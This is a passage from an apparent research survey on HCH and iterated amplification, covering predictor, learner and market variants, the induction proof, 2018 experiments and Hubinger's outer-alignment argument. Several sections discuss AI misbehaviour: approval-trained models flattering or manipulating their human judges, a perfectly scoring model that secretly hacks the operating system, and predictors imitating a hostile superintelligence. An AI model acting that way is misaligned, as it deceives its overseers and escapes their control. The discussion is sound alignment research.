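Christiano also gave an example of a single step. A copy who gets the question "List some facts that relate humans, age, and the ocean" might reply that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. Answering this way takes knowledge of the world and would be hard to replace with a rule. This example is his best answer to the worry about human transistors, because the copy sees very little and still does something that requires a person.

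The example also supports Dai, though, because he had noticed the ambiguity by reading the sentence. Christiano's method finds the ordinary reading, but Christiano thought the copies would have to go much deeper to find the other one, in which the undisciplined children tended not to be able to sit still. They might have to search a very large collection of text for similar phrases.

He then asked how such a system would learn from a mistake, for example, if it chose the wrong meaning and a customer sent the translation back. A commenter suggested that copies could start from the correct answer and work down the tree, asking at each point which replies would have to change. Dai replied that a programmer debugging translation software knows the language, and so can read an intermediate result and see that it makes no sense. A copy who sees only fragments can't do this. The commenter thought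 H could design the tree to make errors easier to trace, but neither of them worked out how.

### Why there is little evidence

Christiano expected practical experience to make many of these issues obvious, since a person can play H using simple software. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. He came away considerably more optimistic about the method in general, but unsure whether people could soon use it to automate programming. This was his impression of his own idea, and he didn't report any measurements.

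The criticism was most active in 2018, when Christiano offered money for objections to his approach. According to *Prize for probable problems*, he awarded $5,000 for Dai's post and the surrounding discussion, $3,000 for an argument that security would be harder to improve than people might think, and $2,000 for Saunders's explanation of overseers who see only small messages. All the prizes concerned security or the drawbacks of working in small pieces.

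Interest then faded. One LessWrong reader searched the site for "meta-execution" and "security amplification", Christiano's name for making attacks harder to find, and found only one passing reference from the previous three years. The reader asked whether people no longer thought the problem was important or had just run out of ideas. One commenter, speaking only for himself, said the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and he saw no reason to expect the bureaucracy to behave well. Donovan asked what the level of indirection was for and offered a guess, but nobody else answered.

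## Replacing the perfect copies with a predictor, a learner or a market

Every version of HCH so far needs perfect copies of H, which nobody can make. When Christiano introduced HCH, he therefore also defined three versions that use something realizable in their place:

- **HCHᴾ** is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what H would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ** is what a reinforcement learning algorithm A (a program that learns by trial and error to get high scores) outputs when it maximizes H's evaluation. H can consult max-HCHᴬ before he evaluates the output.
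- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** is a market's prediction of what H will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

All three definitions refer to themselves, as the definition of HCH does. If P never made a mistake, HCHᴾ would satisfy J = R[J], the equation that defines H's considered judgment. With a real predictor, the answers also depend on P's errors.

### Predicting one person or a whole tree

Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P has to predict what an infinite tree of people would answer. Nobody can run that tree, so P has no examples of its answers to learn from. For HCHᴾ, P only has to predict what one person would write after asking P some questions. Anyone can check that prediction by giving the question to the real H, letting him consult P, and reading his answer.

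The multiplication of 351 by 5019, which is three levels deep, shows the difference. Suppose P gets only 3 × 5019 wrong, and H doesn't check the replies he gets:

| Question | Replies H gets from P | What H would write | What P predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 | 15,067 |
| 300 × 5019 | 15,067 | 1,506,700 | 1,506,700 |
| 351 × 5019 | 1,506,700; 250,950; 5,019 | 1,762,669 | 1,762,669 |

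P correctly predicts H's answers to the last two questions, yet its final answer is 1,000 too high. If P had given the correct product, 1,761,669, it would have mispredicted H, who adds up whatever numbers he receives. A predictor of HCH would have to give 1,761,669, but could use any method, including multiplication. This is why Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, although it is easier to build.

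Rafael Harth suggested defining HCHᴾ one level at a time. P first learns to predict H working alone, then H consulting that first predictor, and so on. Harth's formula leaves H out of the later levels, presumably by mistake. Each level needs its own round of training, so a real system stops after a finite number of levels.

### A log of questions and answers

Christiano described a way to use a predictor before he named HCH. Arbital's text on considered judgment assumes a very good program, Predict( ), that takes a sequence of observations and outputs a likely next one. The program picks this observation at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it doesn't always output the most likely one.

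The system keeps a log L of questions, each followed by H's answer. To answer a question Q, it predicts the entry that would come next if Q were added to the log, so J(Q) = Predict(L + Q). When a user asks a question, the system returns this prediction, and 1% of the time it also generates a random question. H spends a few days answering the random question, consulting J along the way, and the system adds the question and his answer to the log.

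If Predict( ) is always right, J is H's considered judgment. H writes the entry after any question with J's help. That entry is R[J], and J predicts it.

H can be involved so rarely because the system predicts what he would have said if it had asked him. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* applies the same idea to machines that trade assets or operate heavy machinery, which would have perhaps a 0.001% chance of consulting a person about each decision. A machine that made 1,000 decisions a day would consult someone about once every 100 days. That person could spend hours on a decision the machine made in seconds. Christiano didn't think the chance could fall to zero, because the predictor needs examples and the person needs practice.

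### Training on the right questions

This first design fails if Predict( ) makes even rare mistakes. A question can be any file of up to a gigabyte, and nearly all such files are gibberish. A predictor could be right about 99.999% of them by learning how H responds to gibberish and still be wrong about every question anyone would want to ask.

Random questions are a problem for H as well. If 100,000 coin flips spelled out a sensible question about scientific method, he would rightly suspect something odd was going on. He might still answer normally, but whether he would is hard to predict and nearly impossible to test.

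Christiano's fix is to have Predict( ) supply the training questions. Each entry in the log L is now either a 0 followed by a question and H's answer, or a 1 followed by only a question, which must be one that J has actually had to answer. J(Q) becomes Predict(L + [0] + Q), and Predict(L + [1]) produces a question of the kind J usually gets.

Suppose a user asks for 351 × 5019 and the 1% chance comes up:

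1. J answers the user.
2. Predict(L + [1]) produces a training question, such as "What is 300 × 5019?"
3. H works on this question. He asks J for 3 × 5019 and writes 1,505,700.
4. The system picks one of the questions J has just answered, either the user's 351 × 5019 or H's 3 × 5019.
5. The system flips a coin. On heads, it logs a 0, the training question and H's answer. On tails, it logs a 1 and the question it picked in step 4, and H's answer goes unused.

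H's own questions therefore enter the log, and later training questions resemble them. If H always made one call, then in the long run half the training questions would resemble the ones users ask, a quarter would come from one level down, an eighth from two levels down, and so on. This trains P on questions from every level without anyone having to build the tree.

### Mistakes that the checks miss

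The repair can miss rare mistakes. Suppose Predict( ) goes wrong on a type of question that makes up one in 10,000 of those it gets. In a million user questions, it makes the mistake about 100 times. But H gets a training question of that type only about once, and half the time his answer doesn't enter the log.

In *active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano treats errors in situations that people rarely or never check as a more fundamental problem than a few catastrophic errors. He imagines a predictor that assigns a 50% probability to its observations coming from a simulation run by an adversary. The simulation might differ from reality on only a few strategically chosen questions, but H's answer to any one of them would rule out the simulation. Christiano wants to use the predictor's output to find such questions early, and presents this as an open problem.

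Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* suggests that a system should recognize unfamiliar situations, then ask a person or do something known to be safe. Ought sees predicting what people conclude after long thought as similar to the first step of training, when H has little help. Asking for guidance would make checks less random, but it works only if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

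Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another difficulty in a comment on Arbital. Suppose that in any 100 rounds of instructions, a person would say some crucial thing at least once. The best guess for any single round leaves it out, so a machine that always makes the best guess never produces it. Drawing at random from the probabilities, as Predict( ) does, is only a partial solution. If each round independently has a 1% chance of including the crucial thing, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 rounds includes it. Yudkowsky expected the reply that the person would be very likely to say it by the hundredth round, so a good predictor would include it by then, but this requires the predictor to keep track of what hasn't been said yet.

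### A learner between the people

In max-HCHᴬ, a learner A proposes an answer, and H scores it instead of writing his own. Before scoring, H can ask any questions he likes, such as whether the answer contains a mistake. Each reply is also an output of A, chosen to score well with an H who could ask questions of his own. The tree therefore alternates between people and learners that try to maximize their scores.

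This helps when an answer is easier to check than to find. If A is asked for the smaller prime factor of 8,051, it can propose 83 by any method, and H only needs to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and that both factors are prime. But this setup doesn't favor a correct answer over a wrong one that H would score just as highly, so an argument that a tree of people is safe doesn't automatically apply to it.

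Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a similar system in enough detail to program. Learner A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. The rest of the time, a second learner, B, can challenge the proposal. If B stays silent, it scores 0 and the action goes ahead. If B objects, H gives A and B each a score of 1 or −1, and the system asks A for a new action. B should therefore object when it thinks H is more likely than not to agree with the challenge.

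H can use more agents of the same kind to help him judge, and B can challenge everything those agents propose. Christiano emphasized that somebody could write this code immediately, although he didn't expect the learning algorithms of the time to handle the task well.

A more ambitious version of the learner would maximize the score given by HCH itself. In the Arbital version of his post, Christiano considered this much more likely to produce good actions. But nobody can find out what score HCH would give, so there is no feedback to train on.

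Training with real feedback limits how long H can reflect. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he might have a week to reflect with existing AI systems, while an ideal process could take much longer. Christiano hoped the shorter time would be enough because H only has to judge an action in light of the information the system has. For example, if the system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, H needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the evidence and time available to the system, rather than find out where the diamond actually is.

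### What a market adds

HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ replaces P with a group of traders. Christiano left the details of the market open. In a simple version, traders could buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if H says "yes", so a price of 70 cents amounts to a 70% forecast. H could look up the prices for related questions before answering, and traders could get their money back if H never answered.

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* describes a later relative that uses two models. One predicts what H will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and the other writes text to move H's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing. In the limit, the first model should predict what H would think after seeing all the relevant information. In this simple version, H reads arguments but doesn't consult the market about sub-questions.

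*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making beyond yes/no forecasts. Copies of a model take turns giving H information until none predicts a gain from adding more. H then uses everything he has read to estimate how much each message improved his decision, and rewards the copy that sent it with that amount minus the message's cost.

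They also show how this can fail. Suppose H prefers option 0, but option 1 is better by one unit. A cheap message would persuade him to switch, but a second cheap message would wrongly persuade him to switch back, and correcting the second message would cost 100. No copy sends the first message, because another copy would counter it and nobody would pay 100 to defend a gain of one. H therefore keeps the worse option even though every copy knows which is better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much H can lose this way, based on the cost of defending the correct information.

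### A careful person or a capable system

In Christiano's best case, all three versions are as capable as the predictor, learner or traders they use, and also reflect H's enlightened judgment, at least if H is wise and prudent. They can't be more capable than those components, because the components produce every answer. Christiano didn't know whether to expect the three versions to match their components, but he guessed that max-HCHᴬ probably could and that HCHᴾ and HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ probably couldn't.

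He didn't explain this guess, but one likely reason is that a predictor has to report what H would say even when it could give a better answer. Suppose P could translate a French sentence well, but H would translate it badly even after consulting HCHᴾ. If P predicts H correctly, HCHᴾ gives the bad translation. Learner A can offer its own good translation, and H only has to recognize that it is good, with help. This advantage disappears if H can't tell a good translation from a bad one.

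Christiano also thought that the more guarded H is about P's replies, the less capable the system will be, but the more likely it is to reflect H's interests. If H ignores every reply, P can't mislead him, but HCHᴾ is no better than a prediction of H working alone. If H only relays replies, HCHᴾ can give any answer, just as HCH can, and reflects none of H's judgment. Christiano wanted to know whether a prudent person could use the replies while avoiding both problems.

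With a learner, caution can mean refusing to approve anything H doesn't understand. Christiano's example is a program that flies a drone. Training it on how well the drone flies seems much easier than training it to explain why each motor command is right. If H insists on an explanation for every command, the drone will probably fly worse.

Imitation doesn't remove the tension either. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), William Saunders, writing as William_S, pointed out that the H whom a model imitates could search through every possible answer and choose the highest-scoring one. With unlimited computation, the result would be the same as training a learner to maximize the score. Wei Dai replied that if H limits his search for safety, a model that imitates him should too. Saunders agreed that people could instruct H to limit his searches, but thought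 it might be hard to do so while keeping the system capable. They would also have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

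## Why imitative amplification is said to approach HCH

Alignment researchers often say that imitative amplification, which repeatedly trains a model M on the answers H gives with M's help, approaches HCH. If the imitation is perfect, the claim follows from a short proof about trees of limited depth. Real training falls short of the proof's assumptions in several ways.

### The training rule

Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure that Hubinger calls Amp(M). H reads a question, asks M a sub-question, reads the reply and chooses the next sub-question. After a fixed number of these exchanges, he writes his answer. M answers each sub-question without consulting anyone, so Amp(M) never has more than two levels.

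Amp is another name for the function R, so Amp(M) = R[M]. The only difference is that J in R[J] can be any function, while M is a trained model.

Let M₀ be the initial model. In each round, the engineers freeze the current model Mₙ, record the answers H gives with its help, and train a new model Mₙ₊₁ to imitate Amp(Mₙ). The imitation is perfect if, for every question, Mₙ₊₁ gives each possible answer with the same probability as H does when consulting Mₙ.

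H doesn't have to answer every training question himself. Hubinger notes that the procedure is effectively the same if M replaces H some fixed fraction of the time, or whenever M can predict with high confidence what he would do. This saves H's time but adds another place where the imitation can go wrong.

### Each round adds a level

If every round imitates perfectly, then after n rounds the model gives the same answers as depth-n HCH with M₀ at the bottom.

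The proof is by induction. Before any training, the model is M₀, and depth-0 HCH is whatever we put at the bottom, which is also M₀. Now suppose the claim holds after n rounds, so that Mₙ gives every answer with the same probability as HCHₙ. It then makes no difference to H which of the two he consults, and therefore

Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ) = R[Mₙ] = R[HCHₙ] = HCHₙ₊₁

Perfect imitation gives the first equality, and the last is the definition of a tree with one more level.

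This takes less work than running a deep tree directly. If H makes three calls on every question, a depth-10 tree contains 29,524 copies of H, which together consult M₀ 59,049 times. In the tenth round of training, one H produces a training answer by making three calls to M₉. Each extra level requires another round of training instead of tripling the work. Users can also add one level beyond those reached in training by letting H consult the finished model.

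M₀ is usually a poor substitute for H, so it matters how long its influence lasts. Suppose M₀ replies 1 to every question. H splits 351 × 5019 as before, works out 3 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 in his head, and trusts any reply he gets:

| Question | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5019 | 1 | 15,057 | 15,057 | 15,057 |
| 50 × 5019 | 1 | 250,950 | 250,950 | 250,950 |
| 1 × 5019 | 1 | 5,019 | 5,019 | 5,019 |
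| 300 × 5019 | 1 | 100 | 1,505,700 | 1,505,700 |
| 351 × 5019 | 1 | 3 | 256,069 | 1,761,669 |

After one round, the model M₁ is right about everything H can do alone. But it gives 300 × 5019 as 100, because H asked M₀ for 3 × 5019, received 1 and appended two zeros. M₂'s answer to the original question still includes that 100. From M₃ onwards the answer is correct, and it would be the same whatever M₀ had replied. After three rounds, the answer to a question that takes three levels of copies no longer depends on the starting model.

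With a better starting model, training would reach the same result sooner. But different starting models lead to the same result only because H eventually reaches questions he answers himself. If he merely relays a question, every round of training preserves M₀'s answer. Engineers today would start from a language model already trained on a large part of the internet, so on any matter H never decides for himself, the final model would repeat what the starting model learned from that text.

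### When training has nothing left to change

Hubinger describes HCH as the fixed point of the Amp operator. If M already gives the same answers as Amp(M), another round of perfect imitation changes nothing, so this kind of training stops. The condition M = Amp(M) is the same as J = R[J], the equation Christiano wrote to define a person's considered judgment, with the trained model M as J and Amp as R.

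Training may never reach that point. If H reverses every reply and M₀ always outputs "yes", the model alternates between "no" and "yes" forever, as the depth-limited trees do.

Smaller steps can fix this. Suppose each step moves M only a tenth of the way towards Amp(M). If M says "yes" with probability p, the next model does so with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is a fifth closer to one half than p was. Starting from certain "yes", p is about 0.506 after twenty steps. Similarly, in experiments by Christiano and colleagues, H's stand-in consulted a running average of recent versions of the model, and early tests suggested that this made training more stable. However, the induction no longer applies exactly, because a model that moves in small steps matches a tree whose branches end at different depths.

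### What the limit takes for granted

In a footnote, Hubinger says that for imitative amplification to lead to HCH would require "training a perfect predictor over all possible inputs". This requires infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Even with Christiano's limit on the length of a question, H could answer only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. If H sometimes answers at random, one example per question isn't enough either. It takes roughly ten thousand answers to tell a person who says "yes" half the time from one who says it 49% of the time.

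The induction also assumes that H stays the same, but real people improve with practice or get bored. If H has learned to split questions well by the third round, M₃ corresponds to a tree with an experienced H at the root and a beginner two levels down. Ordinary HCH consists of copies of one person at one moment, so this tree is different, though it may be no worse.

### Predictions that make themselves true

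For some questions, the equation M = Amp(M) has several solutions, or fixed points. Under plain imitation, M₀ and H together determine every later model, and therefore which fixed point training reaches. This is harder to predict if M is capable enough to anticipate the result of its own training.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers the possibility that a model might predict what the finished model will say instead of what H will write in the current round. Ideally this only makes training faster, since the engineers were going to get the finished model anyway. If every sub-question is a strict reduction of the original, there is in theory only one fixed point, and an early guess can't change it. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that the final answer to 3 × 5019 will be 15,067, H still works out the answer alone and provides 15,057 as the target.

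When H relays a question to the model, nothing corrects the model's guess. If the model predicts that the finished model will answer "yes", it outputs "yes", H passes this on, and "yes" becomes the training target. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, people might not always manage strict reductions, and then the early models' guesses essentially determine the outcome. If those models tended to give whichever answers made the world easiest to predict, the result could be very unsafe.

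A worse case is a model that predicts text from a hostile superintelligence pretending to take part in amplification. Any later model that tries to predict the outcome of training would then have to predict the superintelligence too, so one bad round could corrupt all later rounds. This is speculation about predictors much more capable than those in any amplification experiment so far, but it shows that a model can deviate from what the induction describes by predicting too well, not just by predicting too poorly.

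### Questions outside the training set

H's sub-questions often differ from the questions users ask. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover both, and they leave this to the designer.

Training could easily have gone wrong on one of their tasks, in which the model learns where an item ends up after someone applies the same shuffle k times, for k from 2 to 63. H's stand-in halves k at each level, so the answers for large k depend on the answers for small k. If the designers had picked k evenly, about 52% of the questions would have been about 32 or more shuffles and only 3% about two or three. They instead gave each doubling of k (2–3, 4–7, and so on up to 32–63) the same share, so 20% of the questions were about two or three shuffles.

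When a question is missing from training, the model has to generalize from the others, and it may not answer as the tree would have. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained small models to add long numbers, using targets made by adding shorter blocks and writing the sums side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, because 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, but it fails for 1160 + 2245, where 60 + 45 = 105 and the method gives 33,105 instead of 3,405. When they removed such sums from the training data, the model did better than the block method and learned to solve them, perhaps because it had seen digits carried within a block.

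A trained model can also do worse than a tree would. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues trained a model to write chains of text-processing commands. After three rounds, the model got 88% of the test chains right when its training had included all their commands in longer chains, but 46% when its training had included each command only on its own. A tree that looked up each command separately and joined the results wouldn't have had this difficulty.

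### Imperfect imitation

Even on questions from the training set, M will be somewhat worse than Amp(M). *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes each round as producing a model that is stronger than the old one but much weaker than H and the old model together. Errors can also accumulate as H makes more calls to M. If H relies on ten replies that are each wrong 1% of the time, up to 10% of H's answers can be wrong, and the next model learns from those answers.

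### A model too small for its teacher

More data and more careful training don't help if the model is too small to do what its teacher does. With three calls per question, M₁₀ is supposed to immediately give the answer that 29,524 copies of H would reach. At fifteen minutes per copy, that is about 7,400 hours of work, so the model has to find shortcuts.

On Hubinger's assumptions, weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that no polynomial-time program can solve all of these problems, so a model that answers in polynomial time can't match the tree on every question, however long it is trained.

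According to Wei Dai's summary of an email conversation with Christiano, Hubinger and William Saunders, Christiano thought imitative amplification had a big problem once Amp(M) became too capable for the kind of model being trained to imitate it. He thought that getting as close as possible to HCH would then not give good results unless the engineers had a rather sophisticated way of measuring "close".

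Arithmetic shows why the measure matters. Suppose training rewards the model for each digit it gets right, and the correct product is 1,761,669. The answers 1,761,668 and 7,761,669 both have six of the seven digits right, so they earn the same reward, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 6 million. This isn't a problem for a model that can reproduce the whole answer, but a smaller model needs to know which digits matter most, and copying doesn't teach it that. Similarly, a model could faithfully copy nineteen steps of a twenty-step plan and leave out the safety check.

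Dai suggested that H could simplify his answers for the model, as a teacher does for a child. H could gradually make the material harder, and when the model stopped learning, go back and try another way of teaching it. Dai got no reply. This would change the target, because an H who writes for a limited pupil gives different answers from an H who answers as well as he can. If training succeeded, the limit would be an HCH in which H answers as a teacher.

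The other solution is to have H score M's answers, as in max-HCH, so that a small model can give the best answer it is capable of. Dai cited Christiano's worry as one reason Christiano and Ought moved toward this approach.

### Does the trained model resemble a tree?

*List of resolved confusions about IDA* says that iterated amplification seems confusing even compared with other topics in AI alignment. People often disagree, for instance, about how it relates to HCH. Rohin Shah's explanation of the imitation-based version fits the induction. He distinguishes a base agent of human ability from the powerful agent made up of the whole system. In HCH, the powerful agent is the entire infinite tree. In iterated amplification, it is the trained model, or H together with the model. This agent starts out only as capable as the base agent and matches the infinite tree in the limit.

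Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, seems to contradict this. He writes that no agent in the process ever thinks in a way that resembles HCH. The process most resembles HCH during amplification, when copies of the current model divide a task among themselves. After training, the new model can work in any way.

The two accounts are compatible because Shah describes which answers the system gives and Zhu describes how it arrives at them. A pocket calculator, for example, gives the same product as the five copies of H without splitting 351 into 300, 50 and 1. Christiano and colleagues also say that questions are divided into sub-questions only to produce training data, and that the model may learn to solve a problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient.

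This also limits what we can infer about the model M from the tree. In a real tree, someone could read the messages to find the copy who made a mistake, but M contains no such messages. Two models can agree with the tree on every training question while using quite different methods, so they may answer the next question differently.

Zhu adds that we should picture a cautious, cooperative AI assistant in each box of the tree, such as a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia, rather than a human. In the induction, each box contains whoever or whatever plays H during training. That can be a person who answers all the questions or, as Hubinger allows, a model that stands in for the person, along with the model's errors. Zhu also describes a broader plan than Shah does, in which engineers reward the new model for good behavior and inspect its reasoning as well as having it imitate. The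 proof that each round adds a level doesn't cover that plan. Zhu also says he is still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of the model's thinking.

### The experiments of 2018

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested whether this kind of training works at all when the target keeps moving. A hand-written program played H in five tasks:

| Question for the model | How the program divided it | Times researchers ran the program |
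|---|---|---|
| Where is an item after k repetitions of a shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half, and one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions that refer to each other? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition and combine them | 6,000 |
| What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
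| How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points? | Find the first point on the way, measure from there and add one | 24,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one and ask about that instead | 20,000 |

To run the program less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate its choices, and that model produced most of the training answers. The main model never saw a correct answer to a whole question. It could still rely on basic facts, because whenever the program queried one, such as whether two points were directly linked, the researchers' software returned the correct answer.

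The model learned all five tasks. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But that model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the program runs in the table add up to only 67,000 for all five tasks. OpenAI said it aimed to match ordinary training with less information, not to beat it.

Training on the shuffles closely followed the induction. The model first mastered two and three repetitions, which the program could work out without help, and then larger numbers, one doubling at a time. For 63 repetitions, the chain runs through 31, 15, 7 and 3, so it has five levels. At each level, the program with the model's help was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level below, because it needed several correct replies at once, and the model was less accurate still. These losses stayed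 small over five levels, but that is far short of the infinite depth of HCH.

In the network task, the method for finding the first point on a route begins by asking for the first point on the same route. The question leads back to itself, so the induction never removes the dependence on the starting model. But the program sometimes picks a neighboring point at random and keeps whichever candidate is closer to the destination, so the model's answer tends to improve from one round to the next. Training can find the right answer even when a question isn't well-founded, provided H can compare answers reliably.

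Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. They planned to remove this and other simplifications later. So the results support the claim that a model can learn to match the amplified version of itself on small, tidy problems when H is a program.

### Language models that learn from their own combined answers

Shin and colleagues cite the 2018 work as a precedent and come closest to repeating it with newer models. In each round, a model answers the parts of a problem, a fixed rule or the model itself combines the answers, and the researchers train the model to give the combined answer directly.

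One of their tasks allows a rough comparison with the tree. A small model learned to find routes through a single room, then through grids that grew by one room each round, up to thirteen rooms. The researchers labeled each larger grid by joining the model's routes through the grid's parts. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms finished with an average of 80.9% on grids of two to thirteen rooms, while one that began with 79.9% finished with 19.4%.

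If the starting models had gone through each room separately and made independent mistakes, they would have averaged about 96% and 25%. Perfect imitation would have reached those figures, so after twelve rounds both models were noticeably worse than the tree they were learning from. But they answered in one go, and the stronger one could solve grids far larger than any it had started with.

On questions that require facts from several passages, Shin and colleagues ran three rounds with language models of different sizes. Models that learned from combined answers improved, while models that learned from their own direct answers hardly did. In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's combined answers were right, compared with 65% for the largest, and the smallest gained least. Their condition for combined answers to beat direct ones is that the chance of a mistake in any part, plus the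 chance that the combining rule fails even when every part is right, must be smaller than the chance that the model gets the whole question wrong by itself.

The researchers chose how to divide all of these tasks into smaller questions, so nobody had to decide what to ask, which is most of what H does in HCH. The work therefore tests whether a model can learn to reproduce the answers of a slightly larger system, over at most twelve rounds. It provides little evidence about where a person's own questions would lead.

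Other recent systems have less in common with the proof. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) presents four language models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, trained by what the company calls iterated distillation and amplification. A model reasons at length before answering, and is then trained to anticipate the result. The largest model's chains of reasoning were 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a comparable model. No person divides the questions, so a fixed point, if the process reached one, would be a kind of reflective equilibrium for the model rather than for H, in which the model's immediate answers agreed with those it reached after long reasoning.

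*LADDER* (2025) has a model turn problems it can't solve into easier ones, solve those and learn from the solutions by reinforcement learning. It also checks the solutions, which provides a training signal that HCH lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that self-improvement is most powerful when such checks are easy to run. These checks help the model find correct answers, but they also train it to stop imitating H wherever H would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained their small recursive model on the work of a model sixty times its size, so it didn't learn from an amplified version of itself.

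A direct test would compare a trained model with an actual tree of people. If each person makes ten calls, a three-level tree needs 111 people per question, or about 28 hours of work at fifteen minutes per person. This is feasible for a few dozen questions and would show how much the model differed from its target after three rounds.

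## Why HCH was chosen as the target, and whether the argument holds

Engineers don't have to train a model to copy a person's answers. They could reward it for answers the person approves of, or for winning debates, and either method might produce a more capable system. In a forum post in early 2020, Evan Hubinger argued that copying is nevertheless the best choice for safety, because it leads to HCH and we have some idea what HCH is like. His argument has four premises:

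1. A training objective is safer if every model that satisfies it perfectly is trying to do what we want.
2. HCH is what satisfies the objective of imitative amplification perfectly.
3. HCH contains only people, whom we can choose and instruct.
4. Such a group of people would try to do what we want.

### What a perfect score guarantees

Hubinger divides alignment into two questions. The first, outer alignment, is whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training will produce such a model. HCH matters mainly for outer alignment.

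The objective is usually a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. Hubinger calls a loss "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. If the loss were the number of user complaints, one model could get it to zero by solving users' problems and another by frightening users into silence, so the loss would not meet this condition.

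A commenter asked why the definition says "trying", since a perfect model would surely succeed. Hubinger replied that he wanted to count HCH as aligned even though it makes honest mistakes. For example, a copy of H who gets a multiplication wrong is still trying to help.

Real models never reach the lowest possible loss. Hubinger cares about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful when people or machines push hard on it. Researchers distinguish four ways this happens, which exam scores can illustrate:

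| Kind of failure | Example | If the loss is outer aligned at optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal | Scores reflect understanding until students do nothing but memorize past papers | Almost ruled out |
| Causal | A school adds ten marks to every score, and nobody understands any more than before | Almost ruled out |
| Regressional | The top student was partly lucky | Possible before the optimum |
| Adversarial | A student cheats | Possible before the optimum |

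So the condition doesn't make an imperfect model safe. Hubinger argues that a model comes closer to HCH as it gets better at copying H, whereas one that gets better at winning approval may only be getting better at flattery.

Ofer, another commenter, objected that no loss can meet the definition. For any model with a perfect score, there could be a second model that gives the same answers but hacks the computer's operating system first. Both would score perfectly because the loss depends only on the answers. Ofer later added that there might be exceptions if the loss also depended on something else, such as the model's complexity.

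Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can affect anything as part of its output. The second model's output then differs from the first's. This answer preserves the definition, but engineers who compare two pieces of text aren't measuring all those channels. The answer also doesn't cover Ofer's other example, a model that harms simulated minds as it computes, because that harm need not show up in any output.

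### More than one perfect copy

The proof that training adds one level per round assumes that the engineers freeze the model, train the next one and repeat. Hubinger's example of a suitable objective is simpler. It minimizes the difference between M's answer and the answer H gives when he consults M. This loss is zero at every fixed point, where M = Amp(M).

If H asks questions that aren't well-founded, a fixed point can be harmful. For instance, a model that answers everything with the self-copying virus V can have zero loss, and then the loss isn't outer aligned at optimum. It is also misleading to say that this version of HCH contains only people, since no person in it decided to write V.

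Restricting H to well-founded questions would avoid this. Starting from a harmless model might too, but that depends on the training process, and Hubinger meant to show that the objective is safe whatever the process.

He acknowledges in a footnote that a perfect score on a finite set of questions guarantees little about performance on other questions, and he leaves this problem to research on inner alignment.

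### Perfect approval and perfect debate

Hubinger's case also depends on what the alternatives lead to. When a model is trained for approval, H judges its answers with the model's help. The result is max-HCH, a tree with approval-seeking models between the people, rather than a model that gives whatever answer HCH would approve of most. Hubinger thinks max-HCH is unsafe because people already game each other's approval all the time.

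Hubinger considers a repair in which H writes his own answer first, then sees the model's answer and rates how close it is. If H rated honestly, this would amount to copying. Hubinger doubts it would work, because H still reads the model's answer before rating it, and a well-chosen answer could change how H thinks about the comparison.

Researchers designed debate partly to deal with such manipulation, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's tricks. Hubinger worries that a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one, perhaps because it gives an opponent less to attack. But his main objection is that nobody knows what perfect debate looks like. To find out, we would have to predict how two superhuman players would use arbitrary strings of text to influence a human judge. He argues that with HCH we can at least think about the people in the tree and how they interact.

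Theorists have made some progress on debate since then. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses from 2024 onwards prove guarantees against dishonest debaters. In these analyses, an efficient program checks the argument and needs only a few human judgments to catch a false claim. But the proofs treat those judgments as the definition of what is correct, so they don't cover a judge who has been fooled. The paper's own method allows for human error, but its users have to supply two numbers for each round: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

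This weakens Hubinger's contrast but doesn't remove it. The contrast was already less sharp than it sounds, because knowing that HCH is a tree of people doesn't tell us what the tree would answer. For example, Christiano and cousin_it had the same description of a ten-level tree but disagreed about whether it could get anywhere near general relativity.

### Good people in a bad arrangement

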